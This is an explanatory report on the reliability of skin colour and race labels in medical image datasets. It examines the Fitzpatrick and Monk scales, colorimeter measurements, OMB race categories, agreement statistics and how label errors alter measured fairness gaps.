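# Reliability of skin colour and race labels in medical image datasets, and how label errors change measured fairness

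## What skin colour and race labels record, and how agreement is measured

Medical imaging AI models analyse X-rays, other scans and photographs of skin, and return a diagnosis or a risk score. A model can be accurate on average but less accurate for some patients than for others, so researchers test its fairness by sorting the test images by patient group and comparing the model's accuracy in each group. The difference in accuracy between two groups is called the accuracy gap. Calculating it requires a label that places each image in a group, and that label is often one person's judgement of a photograph or an entry in a hospital record.

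*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on photographs from two online dermatology atlases. Annotators from the company Scale AI gave each of 16,577 photographs a Fitzpatrick skin type (FST), a six-step scale from I to VI often used as a scale of skin colour. The team then trained a neural network to recognise 114 skin conditions and tested it on 3,826 photographs not used in training. It identified the right condition in 15.8% of type I images, 28.9% of type V and 15.5% of type VI, where guessing would score under 1%. Relabelling some photographs from V to VI can change both of those types' accuracies, and so the 13-point gap between them, even if the model's predictions stay the same.

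Other teams first merge the types into broader bands. Weir, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research*, cite a test in which three dermatology models all scored lower on types V and VI than on types I and II, by 0.09 to 0.15 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Merging makes the groups bigger and hides small disagreements about type, but it doesn't settle what the types record.

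### Four things a label may stand for

A label may record sensitivity to sunlight (how readily a person's skin burns and tans), physical skin colour (which depends on how much light of each wavelength the skin reflects), skin colour as other people see it, or racial identity. These are loosely correlated, which is why researchers often substitute one for another, but many people would be classified differently depending on which one is recorded.

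Sommers, Fargo and colleagues (2019), in *Are the Fitzpatrick Skin Phototypes Valid for Cancer Risk Assessment*, asked 446 women in Philadelphia and Puerto Rico to pick the description that fitted their skin. Of those who identified as Black or Black Hispanic, 26 women, about one in seven, chose type II or III, whose descriptions both began with the word "fair" and mentioned burning. If an annotator labelled a photograph of one of these women as type V, the label could well be right about how her skin looks, but it would be two or three steps away from the type she chose. Whether the label is an error depends on which of the two it should record.

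People with the same race label can also differ widely in skin colour. Del Bino, Duval and Bernerd (2018), in *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity*, compared instrument readings with Fitzpatrick types assigned by origin. All Asian participants were assigned type V, but the readings showed that those in Japan and China had light or intermediate skin, while those in India and Thailand ranged from light to dark. Weir and colleagues advise researchers not to use race as a stand-in for skin tone, and to balance datasets on both.

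The choice of label depends on the suspected problem. If a model might miss redness because it shows up poorly on dark skin, physical colour is the relevant label. If some patients might get later diagnoses or worse follow-up, and a model learns from the results, racial identity or perceived race is more relevant. The most common scale was designed to measure sensitivity to sunlight, which people auditing image models seldom need to know.

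### Skin colour scales and instruments

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale in 1975 to solve a dosing problem in a psoriasis treatment, in which patients took a drug that makes skin react to light and then received ultraviolet light from a lamp. According to Sommers and colleagues, clinicians had been judging patients by hair and eye colour alone, and some fair-skinned patients had toxic reactions to the light. Fitzpatrick instead asked people how their skin reacted to 45 to 60 minutes of midday summer sun in Boston. People with type I skin burned, peeled and stayed sore for days. Those with type IV skin had no burn after 24 hours and a good tan after a week. Types II and III fell between these.

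That original scale covered only white patients. Fitzpatrick later added type V for brown skin and type VI for black skin, a change Sommers and colleagues date to 1986. Del Bino and colleagues point out that types I to IV are based on the skin's response to ultraviolet light, while V and VI are based on pigmentation or ethnic origin. The scale therefore changes what it measures between types IV and V. Many people with dark skin can't place themselves on it. Sommers and colleagues cite a random sample of 2,085 Black Californians in which 59% answered that none of the descriptions fitted them.

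The scale gradually came to be used as a colour chart. Vasudevan, Vogt and colleagues (2024), in *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, a review by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, note that no agreed palette exists for judging the six types by eye. Each annotator therefore has to decide what type IV skin looks like. They also cite evidence that physicians tend to put non-white patients in types IV to VI on the basis of ethnicity, so some skin colour labels are in effect race labels.

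FST labels can be clinical or estimated. Clinical FST comes from an in-person encounter, through the patient's history of burning and tanning or a clinician's examination. Estimated FST comes from someone looking at an image. A photograph doesn't show how a person's skin reacts to the sun, so the annotator can only judge apparent colour and infer the rest. Nearly all FST labels in large image datasets are estimates, including those of Groh and colleagues. They checked their annotators against 312 photographs that a dermatologist had typed, so their reference labels were also estimates. Clinical FST is imperfect too. Del Bino and colleagues cite a study in which people answered an FST questionnaire again a few months later, and only two in three got the same type.

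The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the Monk Skin Tone scale (MST) as a palette of ten shades, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). A rater picks the shade that best matches the person. According to Google's *A closer look at the research*, ten was a compromise, since raters could hardly use a 40-shade scale reliably and a short one leaves people out. Google and Monk surveyed thousands of US adults, who felt better represented by MST than by the Fitzpatrick scale. That is a good reason to prefer MST for some purposes, but it doesn't show that people are rated accurately on it. Unlike estimated FST, the MST shades have fixed positions in standard colour systems, as Vasudevan and colleagues note, so two raters at least start from the same ten colours.

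MST is meant to record skin colour as other people see it. In a pilot, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, found that ratings depended on who made them. Photographers rated the skin visible in the picture, allowing for the lighting. Dermatologists were more inclined to estimate the person's untanned colour, as they would in a clinic, by working out the colour of skin hidden under the clothes. The team recruited photographers for the main study and used Monk's own ratings as the reference. Perceived colour can't be checked against an instrument reading, so the right answer has to come from some set of viewers, and viewers in different countries don't always see the same shade.

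Physical colour is where instruments come in. A colorimeter is a handheld device that shines its own light on the skin and measures what comes back, which takes the room lighting and the observer's eye out of the matter. It reports the result in CIELAB, a standard system that describes any colour with three numbers. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a* value runs from green to red, and in skin it mostly tracks redness from blood. The b* value runs from blue to yellow. Researchers commonly combine L* and b* into a single number, the individual typology angle (ITA), in degrees:

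ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Sommers and colleagues measured the inner upper arm of each woman in their study. The angle calculated from L* and b* is higher for lighter skin. Women who reported type II had an average L* of 65.1 and an average b* of 17.37, which give an angle of arctan((65.1 − 50) / 17.37), or about 41°. For type VI, the averages were 42.8 and 19.84, which give about −20°.

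Del Bino and colleagues set out the usual bands: very light above 55°, light from 41° to 55°, intermediate from 28° to 41°, tan from 10° to 28°, brown from −30° to 10°, and dark below −30°. The type II average falls exactly on the line between light and intermediate, so the smallest change in either reading would decide its group. The light band spans 14° and the brown band 40°, and Vasudevan and colleagues suggest that equal widths might track melanin, the main skin pigment, more closely. The formula also counts yellower skin as darker when L* is above 50, because the angle falls, and as lighter when L* is below 50, because the angle rises.

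Even with an instrument, someone must decide which skin to measure. Weir and colleagues distinguish baseline colour, best measured where the sun rarely reaches, from colour that sun exposure has altered. A person's inner arm and forehead can therefore give different readings that are both correct. Vasudevan and colleagues add that pressing the probe against the skin can push blood away from the area and change the reading. Some teams instead compute ITA from the pixels of a photograph, so the lighting also affects the value.

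### Race labels

A race label places a person in a social category, so it cannot be checked with a colorimeter. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the categories for federal data. Its standard (OMB, 2024) describes them as socio-political constructs, not as an attempt to define race biologically or genetically. The seven minimum categories are White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, Middle Eastern or North African, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. People may choose more than one.

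Self-identified race is the category a person chooses for themselves. In its standard, OMB prefers self-identification wherever possible. Where it is impossible, someone who knows the person may answer for them, an agency may copy the entry from an existing record, or an observer may use their best judgement, which produces observer-assigned race. Copying is the troublesome method for anyone working with hospital data, because the older entry may be a self-report, a relative's answer or a receptionist's guess, and the copy looks the same in each case. For statistical surveys, OMB requires agencies to document how they obtained the data. Without similar documentation, users of an imaging dataset cannot tell which kind of race label they have.

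During the consultation on the standard, some commenters argued that observer-assigned race measures a different concept from self-identified race, rather than the same concept less well, and that it suits questions about discrimination based on perceived race. This seems right, because if clinicians treat a patient according to the race they see, perceived race is the variable of interest and the patient's own answer is an approximation of it. Most comments on the subject nonetheless leaned towards a ban on collecting race from anyone but the person concerned.

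The categories are also changing. The Middle Eastern or North African category is new, and federal agencies have until March 2029 to comply with the revised standard. OMB (2026) postponed the deadline for agencies' plans by a year, to March 2027, and left the other dates unchanged. Datasets that pool records across these years may therefore hold the same patient under two different labels, even if neither was recorded in error.

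### Measures of agreement

Datasets rarely include the true group for each image, so researchers usually assess labels by having two or more people rate the same images and checking how well their ratings agree. Several statistics measure this agreement, and they can give very different impressions of the same ratings.

Exact agreement is the share of images on which two raters choose the same category. Agreement within one step also counts neighbouring categories as a match, such as III and IV. This is a generous standard on a short scale. Two people choosing among the six FST categories at random, with equal probability, would choose the same category 17% of the time but fall within one step 44% of the time. Agreement within one step is even easier to reach in real image sets, because their labels cluster in the middle of the scale. In the 312-image reference set of Groh and colleagues,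 the dermatologist labelled 245 images II, III or IV. A rater who labelled every image III would be within one step of the dermatologist on 79% of images, and the annotators averaged about 78%.

Cohen's kappa tries to correct for matches that would happen anyway. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce given how often each rater uses each category, and divides by the most that could be left over:

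kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two raters each sort 100 images into light and dark, and each call 90 of them light, they would agree on an average of 82 images by chance alone.

| | Rater B: light | Rater B: dark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: light | 82 | 8 | 90 |
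| Rater A: dark | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 84 of the 100 images. If each had labelled 90% of the images "light" at random, both would have said light on 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and dark on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would have agreed on 82% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If each rater had split the images evenly between light and dark, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

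The low figure reflects a real problem here. Rater A labels ten images as dark, and rater B labels only two of those ten as dark. A fairness test using A's labels would therefore measure accuracy on "dark skin" with mostly different photographs from a test using B's labels.

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, so confusing FST I with II counts as much as confusing I with VI. Weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements on an ordered scale more heavily. With linear weights the penalty grows with the number of steps, and with quadratic weights it grows with the square of that number, so a five-step disagreement counts 25 times as much as a one-step disagreement. Raters who often disagree slightly but rarely by much will score much higher on quadratic-weighted kappa than on plain kappa.

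Goyal, Adio and colleagues (2026), in *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature*, report nearly all of these statistics for one set of labels. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to assign FST to figures in orthopaedic journals, and compared its labels with a dermatologist's on 129 images. The model's label was within one type of the dermatologist's on 90.7% of the images and matched exactly on 45.7%. Exact agreement rose to 67.4% when the team merged the six types into the three groups used in their analysis: light (I and II), medium (III and IV) and dark (V and VI). Kappa for those three groups was only 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.37). Quadratic-weighted kappa on the original six types was 0.47.

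Goyal and colleagues attribute the low kappa partly to unbalanced groups, since 81% of the validation images showed light skin. This is a reasonable partial explanation. Their figures imply that chance would have produced about 58% agreement on the three groups, and the model added 9 percentage points out of a possible 42. But the imbalance doesn't show that the labels are reliable for dark skin, the group that matters most in a fairness test. The paper's percentages work out at six images that the model labelled dark and four that the dermatologist did, which is too few to judge the reliability of a "dark" label, whatever the overall kappa.

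The model also rated skin 0.39 types darker than the dermatologist on average. When it rated 200 figures a second time, it put 87.2% in the same group as before, well above its 67.4% agreement with the dermatologist. Repeating a rating can reveal random error but not a consistent bias. And since the dermatologist was also working from images, even perfect agreement would have shown only that two estimates of FST matched.

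For scales that raters treat as numbers, such as MST from 1 to 10, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the people in the images and not from the raters. By the bands that Vasudevan and colleagues use, an ICC above 0.90 is excellent, 0.75 to 0.90 good, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, and anything lower poor. It comes in two forms that readers easily mix up. Single-rater ICC, which Schumann and colleagues use, describes how dependable one person's rating is. Average-rater ICC describes the mean of several people's ratings, and it is higher because individual quirks partly cancel:

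ICC for the average of k raters = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

where the ICC on the right is the single-rater value. If one rater achieves 0.60, the average of three raters reaches 0.82 and the average of five reaches 0.88. A paper could truthfully report 0.88 for its panel of five, but a dataset in which one person labelled each image gets 0.60. Averaging also does nothing about errors that all the raters share. If a dim photograph makes everyone pick a darker shade, five raters will agree on the wrong answer.

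ICC also depends on how much true skin shade varies in the sample. Suppose rater error has a variance of 0.5. If true shade has a variance of 2, the ICC is 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 0.80. If the same raters, with the same error, rate a group whose true shade has a variance of only 0.5, the ICC falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.50.

Correlation is the least strict of these measures. It shows how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, and is unaffected by a constant offset, so a rater who places everybody two shades too dark still has a perfect correlation with the truth. Vasudevan and colleagues similarly note that a strong correlation between two instruments doesn't establish that either measures what it should. Like ICC, correlation shrinks when the sample covers a narrower range. Sommers and colleagues found a correlation of −0.77 between clinical FST and measured lightness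 across all their participants (negative because higher types mean darker skin). Among the Black participants alone it was −0.23, which means that lightness accounted for about 5% of the variation in type. Some of that drop comes from the narrower range of skin colours, and some from the scale itself, since 71% of those women had chosen type VI, the darkest on the scale.

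## How closely people agree when they rate skin colour from photographs

In the studies that report these figures, two raters choose the same skin colour category for about 40% to 55% of images and come within one category for roughly 90%. Studies' conclusions about agreement differ much more than the ratings do. Some find that crowds of annotators do about as well as dermatologists, or report nearly perfect agreement, while another calls agreement between annotators moderate to low. Much of the apparent conflict comes from how researchers summarise the ratings and from whose skin is in the photographs.

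### Dermatologists and crowds

For *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations* (2022), Groh, Harris and colleagues asked three board-certified dermatologists to independently estimate FST in 320 photographs of skin conditions from dermatology textbooks. Any two dermatologists chose the same type for 50% to 55% of the images and came within one type for 92% to 94%. Correlations between two dermatologists' ratings ranged from 0.84 to 0.86.

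Despite those correlations, the two dermatologists often disagreed about which images showed type VI skin. The first labelled 13 images as type VI and the second labelled 30, with only 12 in common. The first had labelled nearly all of the second's other 18 as type V, so merging V and VI into one group, as some audits do, removes most of this disagreement. The first dermatologist's labels put 57 images in the merged group. The second's labels put 55 of those in the group too, but also added 23 that the first had labelled III or IV. A model's accuracy on dark skin would therefore be measured on 57 photographs or 78, depending on whose labels were used.

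Crowds at two labelling companies, Scale AI and Centaur Labs, labelled the same images. Scale AI's consensus label matched each dermatologist's exactly on 48% to 58% of images, about as often as the dermatologists matched each other. For Centaur Labs the range was 38% to 43%. Both crowds' labels correlated with the dermatologists' labels about as strongly as the dermatologists' labels correlated with each other (0.86 to 0.88 for Scale AI, 0.83 to 0.88 for Centaur Labs), and on that basis Groh and colleagues judge both crowds comparable to experts. This judgement is slightly too favourable to Centaur Labs, because correlation ignores any consistent lean towards lighter or darker types. The crowds also had help, because both companies started from a set of expert labels and Centaur Labs counted only annotators who matched its reference labels at least 40% of the time.

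The textbook images also received far more ratings than images in a working dataset do. Scale AI collected between 378 and 1,094 ratings for each textbook image, but about four per image for Fitzpatrick 17k, the set of 16,577 atlas photographs used in the 2021 accuracy test. To test how the number of ratings affects agreement, the team averaged small random samples of Scale AI's ratings and compared the averages with the first dermatologist's labels. The correlation was 0.74 with three ratings per image, 0.84 with 12 and 0.86 with 24, and it levelled off near 0.88.

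That rise fits the averaging formula for ICC almost exactly if a single crowd rating has an ICC of about 0.45. The same formula gives an ICC of about 0.77 for the average of four ratings. So the claim that crowds match dermatologists holds for the pooled ratings of a dozen or more people, but one crowd worker is much less reliable than one dermatologist.

Groh and colleagues also tested a program that computes ITA from the pixels and converts it to FST. Even with the cut-offs between types set to fit the dermatologists' labels as closely as possible, the program matched each dermatologist exactly on only 27% to 40% of the textbook images, and its correlations with their labels were 0.52 to 0.57. The program first has to identify healthy skin by its colour, and it often includes other parts of the image, such as a dark-skinned patient's white underwear. The researchers advise against labelling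 clinical photographs this way.

### Two crowds on the same dataset

Both companies labelled all of Fitzpatrick 17k. For 15,230 of the images, both gave an FST. At least one company labelled each of the remaining images "not applicable".

| Scale AI's label | Centaur Labs: I | II | III | IV | V | VI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2,461 | 291 | 42 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 2,808 |
| II | 2,400 | 1,559 | 491 | 67 | 12 | 4 | 4,533 |
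| III | 492 | 880 | 1,288 | 394 | 43 | 4 | 3,101 |
| IV | 97 | 302 | 949 | 968 | 327 | 28 | 2,671 |
| V | 18 | 52 | 122 | 470 | 667 | 161 | 1,490 |
| VI | 18 | 9 | 9 | 32 | 209 | 350 | 627 |
| Total | 5,486 | 3,093 | 2,901 | 1,940 | 1,262 | 548 | 15,230 |

The crowds chose the same type for 47.9% of these images and were within one type of each other on 91.0%. They differed by more than one type on the remaining 1,365 images. The table gives a plain kappa of 0.35 and a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.79.

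Where the two crowds disagreed, Scale AI gave the darker type on 6,059 images and Centaur Labs on 1,878. Type I is by far the largest group in Centaur Labs' labels but only the third largest in Scale AI's. The crowds labelled similar numbers of images as type VI, the darkest type, but they agreed on only 350. Another 475 received that label from just one crowd.

Groh and colleagues then asked the three dermatologists to label 140 of these images. The crowds had agreed to within one type on 70 of them and had differed by more than that on the other 70. The dermatologists' correlations with one another were 0.83 to 0.87 on the first set and 0.59 to 0.66 on the second. On the second set, the crowds' correlations with the dermatologists were lower still, at 0.32 to 0.63, and the ITA program's correlations were close to zero. Some photographs are evidently hard for everybody, including experts,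 although experts rate them more consistently than crowds do.

Centaur Labs' annotators could comment on a label they thought was wrong, and on 12 of the 320 textbook images they were confident that the first dermatologist had made a mistake. In five of those cases, the second dermatologist and both crowds agreed that the first dermatologist was off by one skin type. In six, the second dermatologist agreed with the first, and both crowds disagreed with them. In the remaining case, all of them disagreed.

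### Agreement on order but not on category

Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They took facial images from video of 90 surgical patients at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco and made separate crops of the forehead and each cheek. Three annotators rated every crop three times on FST and three times on MST, in random order. The paper reports that the annotators had varied ethnic backgrounds but doesn't give their professions.

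Each of the three annotators was consistent on both scales, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.88. This statistic measures the consistency of repeated ratings and has a maximum of 1. Agreement between annotators depended heavily on which statistic was used to measure it.

| Statistic | What counts as agreement | FST | MST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | Putting the patients in the same order | 0.90 | 0.85 |
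| ICC, average of three annotators (95% interval) | Giving the same values | 0.66 (0.02 to 0.87) | 0.64 (0.02 to 0.85) |
| Weighted kappa, annotators 1 and 2 | Choosing the same or nearby categories | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Weighted kappa, annotators 1 and 3 | As above | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Weighted kappa, annotators 2 and 3 | As above | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, all three | As above | 0.41 | 0.41 |

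Raters can rank patients in the same order but assign them different skin types. Suppose one rater gives four patients types II, III, IV and V, and another rates each patient one type darker, as III, IV, V and VI. Kendall's W and the correlation are both 1 because the rankings are identical, and the two ratings for each patient are within one type of each other. But the raters never choose the same type, so unweighted kappa is −0.23, which is worse than chance.

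In San Francisco, the first two annotators agreed fairly well. The third agreed much less with either of them but ranked the patients in much the same order, so this annotator probably tended to rate skin as lighter or darker than the others did. A different idea of where type III begins would have this effect, and a dim screen might too, since the annotators used their own computers and the team didn't standardise the displays.

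Kendall's W also allows a rough comparison with the dermatologists. With three raters, a W of 0.90 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.85 between pairs, and a W of 0.85 to about 0.78. On FST, the annotators in Cu and colleagues' study therefore correlated with one another about as well as the dermatologists did, although that study reached a pessimistic conclusion and the dermatologist study an optimistic one. The comparison somewhat favours the annotators, because Cu and colleagues averaged each annotator's nine ratings of a patient before ranking, whereas each dermatologist rated an image once.

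The ICCs of 0.66 and 0.64 are for the average of three annotators' ratings. By the formula for averaged ratings, they correspond to only about 0.39 and 0.37 for a single annotator. The intervals are very wide because this form of ICC is meant to apply to other annotators too, and three people are a small sample of possible annotators. One unusual annotator out of three could be a fluke or a sign that such people are common, and there is no way to distinguish the two from this study's data. The study is therefore weak evidence for any particular level of agreement.

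### Annotators' ratings and patients' own

The patients in the same study also rated themselves, using printed copies of both scales. The annotators tended to give darker ratings than the patients' own to those who placed themselves at the light end, and lighter ratings to those who placed themselves at the dark end. Cu and colleagues subtracted each patient's own rating from the annotators' rating and found that the difference correlated with the patient's rating at −0.82 on FST and −0.84 on MST. They suggest that patients favoured the extremes of the scales and annotators the middle.

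Annotators gave darker ratings to patients who rated themselves darker, but their ratings rose by only about 0.27 of a step for each step in the patient's own FST rating, and by about 0.18 on MST. The FST figure follows from the study's regression on the gap between the two ratings (the annotator's minus the patient's). After allowing for facial region and the annotators' confidence, the gap fell by 0.73 for each extra step in the patient's own rating. The abstract describes this as darker self-ratings going with lighter annotator scores, but the scores were lighter only relative to the patients' own ratings.

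Part of this pattern would appear even if nobody favoured the middle or the extremes. Suppose patients and annotators both judge the true shade with some random error. Some patients who pick the darkest shade will have rated themselves too dark. The annotators don't share that error, so on average they will rate this group lighter than it rated itself. Likewise, they will rate patients who picked the lightest shade darker. If the two sets of ratings had equal spread and were uncorrelated, the gap would still correlate with the patient's rating at −0.71. If the two sets correlated at 0.5, the gap's correlation with the patient's rating would be −0.50.

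The observed correlations are stronger than that, which suggests that the annotators also used a narrower range of the scale than the patients did. Averaging several people's ratings narrows the range somewhat, even when no rater is biased towards the middle. The patients chose their shade without a mirror, in rooms with different lighting, and may have been thinking of their arms rather than their cheeks. Without an instrument reading, it is impossible to tell whose ratings were closer to the actual skin colour.

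### Annotators in different countries

Schumann and colleagues, using MST, reported the highest agreement. They photographed 19 models whose skin spans all ten shades, and had every image rated by five trained annotators in each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana. Within each country, the single-rater ICC was 0.90 to 0.96 on a set with one well-lit picture of each model, and 0.82 to 0.95 on a matching set in worse light. They then repeated the exercise on 86,809 faces from Open Images, a large general photo collection, and the ICCs were 0.875 to 0.91.

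These figures compare annotators with others in the same country, so a tendency shared by a whole country doesn't lower them. A separate test showed that ratings varied systematically by country, both for the 19 models and for Open Images. In the researchers' example, Monk rated one model as shade 6, while professional photographers in India mostly chose shades 3 to 5 and those in the United States chose 5 to 7. The photographers' ratings are weak evidence by themselves, because only three of 36 comparisons between the two countries were statistically significant and about two would be by chance. The evidence for a difference between countries comes mainly from the trained annotators, who supplied far more ratings.

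The median of the pooled ratings from all five countries was within one shade of Monk's rating for 18 of the 19 people photographed. It differed from his by an average of 0.78 of a shade in both good and bad light, so the pooled label was close but often not exact.

*Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar difference in a medical dataset. Internet users in the United States contributed 10,408 photographs of their own skin problems. For each contribution, one trained annotator in the United States and one in India chose an MST shade, and the two countries' annotators produced different distributions of skin tone for the same people. With one rating per country, individual habits may explain some of this. The dataset's published label is the median of the two ratings, which does not show which annotator was more accurate. Dermatologists,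 usually one per contribution, also estimated FST from the photographs, and many of their estimates differed from the contributors' self-reported types.

A team that hires all its annotators in one country could therefore report an ICC above 0.9 and still have labels that are, on average, a shade lighter or darker than those annotators in another country would give. This difference moves some people from one group to the other when a test compares people above and below a fixed cut-off, such as shades 1 to 5 against 6 to 10.

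### Why the results differ

The mix of people in the pictures can affect a reliability figure more than the raters' skill does. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) released face photographs of 3,564 people, each given an MST shade by one annotator. Two more annotators rated 1,000 of these people, 100 at each shade. On average, the annotators chose the same shade as each other for 38.8% of people and came within one shade for 88%. Yet the ICC was 0.939 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.935, which the paper calls excellent.

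Both descriptions are right. Alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected if their ratings were shuffled among the people:

alpha = 1 − (average squared disagreement / average squared disagreement expected by chance)

If the 12% of ratings more than one shade apart differ by exactly two shades, the average squared disagreement is 0.492 × 1 + 0.12 × 4, or about 0.97. For two people picked at random from an even spread over ten shades, the average squared difference is 16.5, so alpha is 1 − 0.97/16.5, or about 0.94, very near the published value. Like ICC, alpha would be much lower if the same annotators made the same errors on people with a narrower range of skin tones.

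The patients in the study by Cu and colleagues were much less evenly spread across skin tones, with self-ratings that peaked at type II and shade 4. That must explain some of the difference between an alpha of 0.41 and one of 0.935, but probably not all of it. With errors the size of those in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, alpha would fall to 0.41 only if the patients' shades had a standard deviation of about 0.9, which seems too narrow for a group that was 48% White, 10% Black and otherwise mixed. The rest of the difference most likely comes from the third annotator, who used the scale differently. An even spread doesn't fully explain high agreement either, because Open Images leans strongly towards light skin and its ICCs were still around 0.9.

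People tend to blame image quality first when raters disagree, and Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021) tested this explanation directly in *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*. Three people estimated FST in 1,949 mugshots of Black men, all standing in front of the same grey background. Few photographs of strangers are taken under such controlled conditions, though the range of skin colour was narrow. All three raters chose the same type for only 31% to 36% of the images. Showing them an example face for each type beside the image didn't help. Correcting each image's colours so that the grey background always matched helped slightly. Every pair of raters was then within one type on at least 89% of images, but the raters still centred their ratings on different types.

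Poor lighting makes individual images harder to rate, but it isn't the main reason people disagree. In the hospital study, annotators rated the right cheek 0.39 of a type darker than the forehead on FST, probably because the face was unevenly lit. The left cheek showed no significant difference. People also disagree somewhat when they rate skin in person. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, two raters who saw patients in person reached a weighted kappa of 0.75 on MST, while repeated colorimeter readings had an ICC of 0.98.

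Agreement also depends on what the photograph shows. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) had 165 people rate either portraits or pictures of skin conditions without a full face. Participants marked the lightest and darkest shades they thought plausible on a sliding scale with FST or MST colours beneath it. They agreed significantly more on portraits. Agreement did not differ significantly between FST and MST colours, so switching from FST to MST is unlikely to make annotators more consistent.

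The researchers suggest that annotators may agree more on portraits partly because they share assumptions about which skin colours go with which facial features. A face gives them more information than skin alone, including cues to race and ethnicity. Shared assumptions would raise every agreement statistic without making the labels more accurate. They could also help explain why ratings of Open Images, where annotators saw the whole picture, were more consistent than ratings of cropped foreheads and cheeks.

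Participants also generally marked narrower ranges, meaning they were more certain of their answers, when the scale ran from dark to light instead of light to dark, except for pictures of skin conditions with FST colours. Barrett and colleagues checked whether people's ratings leaned towards their own skin tone and found only a weak, non-significant trend, but 78% of the participants were White and few had dark skin, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Other papers often leave out such details. Of 50 computer vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone, only nine described the process in detail, analysed uncertainty and reported how many people fell in each category.

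The number of raters per label explains much of the remaining difference between studies. Comparing the studies as if each label came from one rater, as far as their figures allow, gives a wide range of agreement.

| Study | Raters | Images | Same category | Within one | Reliability of one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues | Dermatologists | Textbook photographs of skin conditions | 50–55% | 92–94% | 0.84–0.86 (correlation) |
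| Groh and colleagues | Scale AI crowd | The same | Not reported for single raters | Not reported for single raters | About 0.45 (implied) |
| Cu and colleagues | Three annotators | Cropped faces of hospital patients | Not reported | Not reported | About 0.39 on FST, 0.37 on MST (implied) |
| Krishnapriya and colleagues | Three viewers | Mugshots of Black men | 31–36% (all three raters) | At least 89% | Not reported |
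| Schumann and colleagues | Trained annotators in five countries | Portraits of 19 models | Not reported | Not reported | 0.82–0.96 (ICC within a country) |
| Matias and colleagues | Three annotators | Face photographs | 38.8% | 88% | 0.939 (ICC) |

The statistics in the last column differ in how they treat an annotator who consistently rates skin lighter or darker than the others do, so small differences between the figures mean little. The large differences fit the explanations above. The two highest ICCs come from samples that covered the whole MST scale by design and showed whole faces, rated by annotators who had training or detailed instructions. The lowest figures come from crowd workers who hadn't passed a qualifying test and from a small hospital study in which one annotator used the scales differently from the other two.

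For medical imaging, the type of photograph may matter as much as any of these factors. Only the textbook and atlas study measured how well clinicians agree with each other, and it used pictures of diseased skin, often close up. The ICCs above 0.9 come from people without clinical training who rated ordinary portraits, where the face is visible and the skin is mostly healthy. Citing those ICCs to support the labels in a dermatology dataset means relying on results from an easier task.

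## How ratings compare with measured skin colour

Raters can agree and still make the same error. To find such errors, researchers compare the ratings with an instrument reading or an in-person rating of the same skin.

### The same skin in person and in photographs

For *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, a team at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center recruited 64 patients, spread almost evenly across the six clinical FST categories, and examined 1,329 sites on their skin. About half the sites had a mole or other lesion, and the rest were normal skin at 11 standard places, from the forehead to the sole of the foot. Two raters chose an MST shade for the sites in a room with fixed lighting. In 47 patients, the team also took three colorimeter readings at each site of normal skin.

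The raters' weighted kappa on MST averaged 0.75 over the whole body and reached 0.80 on the abdomen, forearm and inner upper arm. They agreed much less when they matched the skin to the 138 swatches of the Pantone SkinTone Guide, with a kappa of 0.45 for how dark the skin was and 0.37 for its undertone.

At least four weeks later, one of the two raters reassessed the patches of normal skin from full-body photographs, taken in ordinary white light and in cross-polarized light, where filters block glare from the skin's surface. From the white-light photographs, the rater chose shades that were on average 0.70 of a step lighter than in person (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.79). From the cross-polarized photographs, the shades were 0.15 of a step darker (0.06 to 0.23). The same person did all these ratings, so differences between raters can't explain the shift. Glare is a likely cause, since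 it adds white light to the picture. With only one rater, it is unclear whether other people's ratings would shift by the same amount.

Suppose one hospital photographs its patients in white light and another uses cross-polarized light. If the lighting has its typical effect, patients at the first hospital will appear about 0.85 of a shade lighter than equally dark patients at the second. A fairness test on the pooled images would then partly measure differences between the hospitals.

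Computing the colour from the image was far less accurate. The team photographed each site through a dermatoscope, a magnifier held close to or against the skin, and calculated ITA from the median pixel colour. Agreement with the colorimeter was close to nil, with an ICC of 0.00 to 0.19 depending on the lighting and on whether the lens touched the skin. This was despite a white-balance calibration of the cameras at the start of the study, which can't be assumed for most clinical archives. The researchers suspect that the lighting mode and each device's colour processing caused the poor agreement. Part of the error may be a constant shift that better calibration could remove, but datasets assembled from old images rarely include the information needed to do that.

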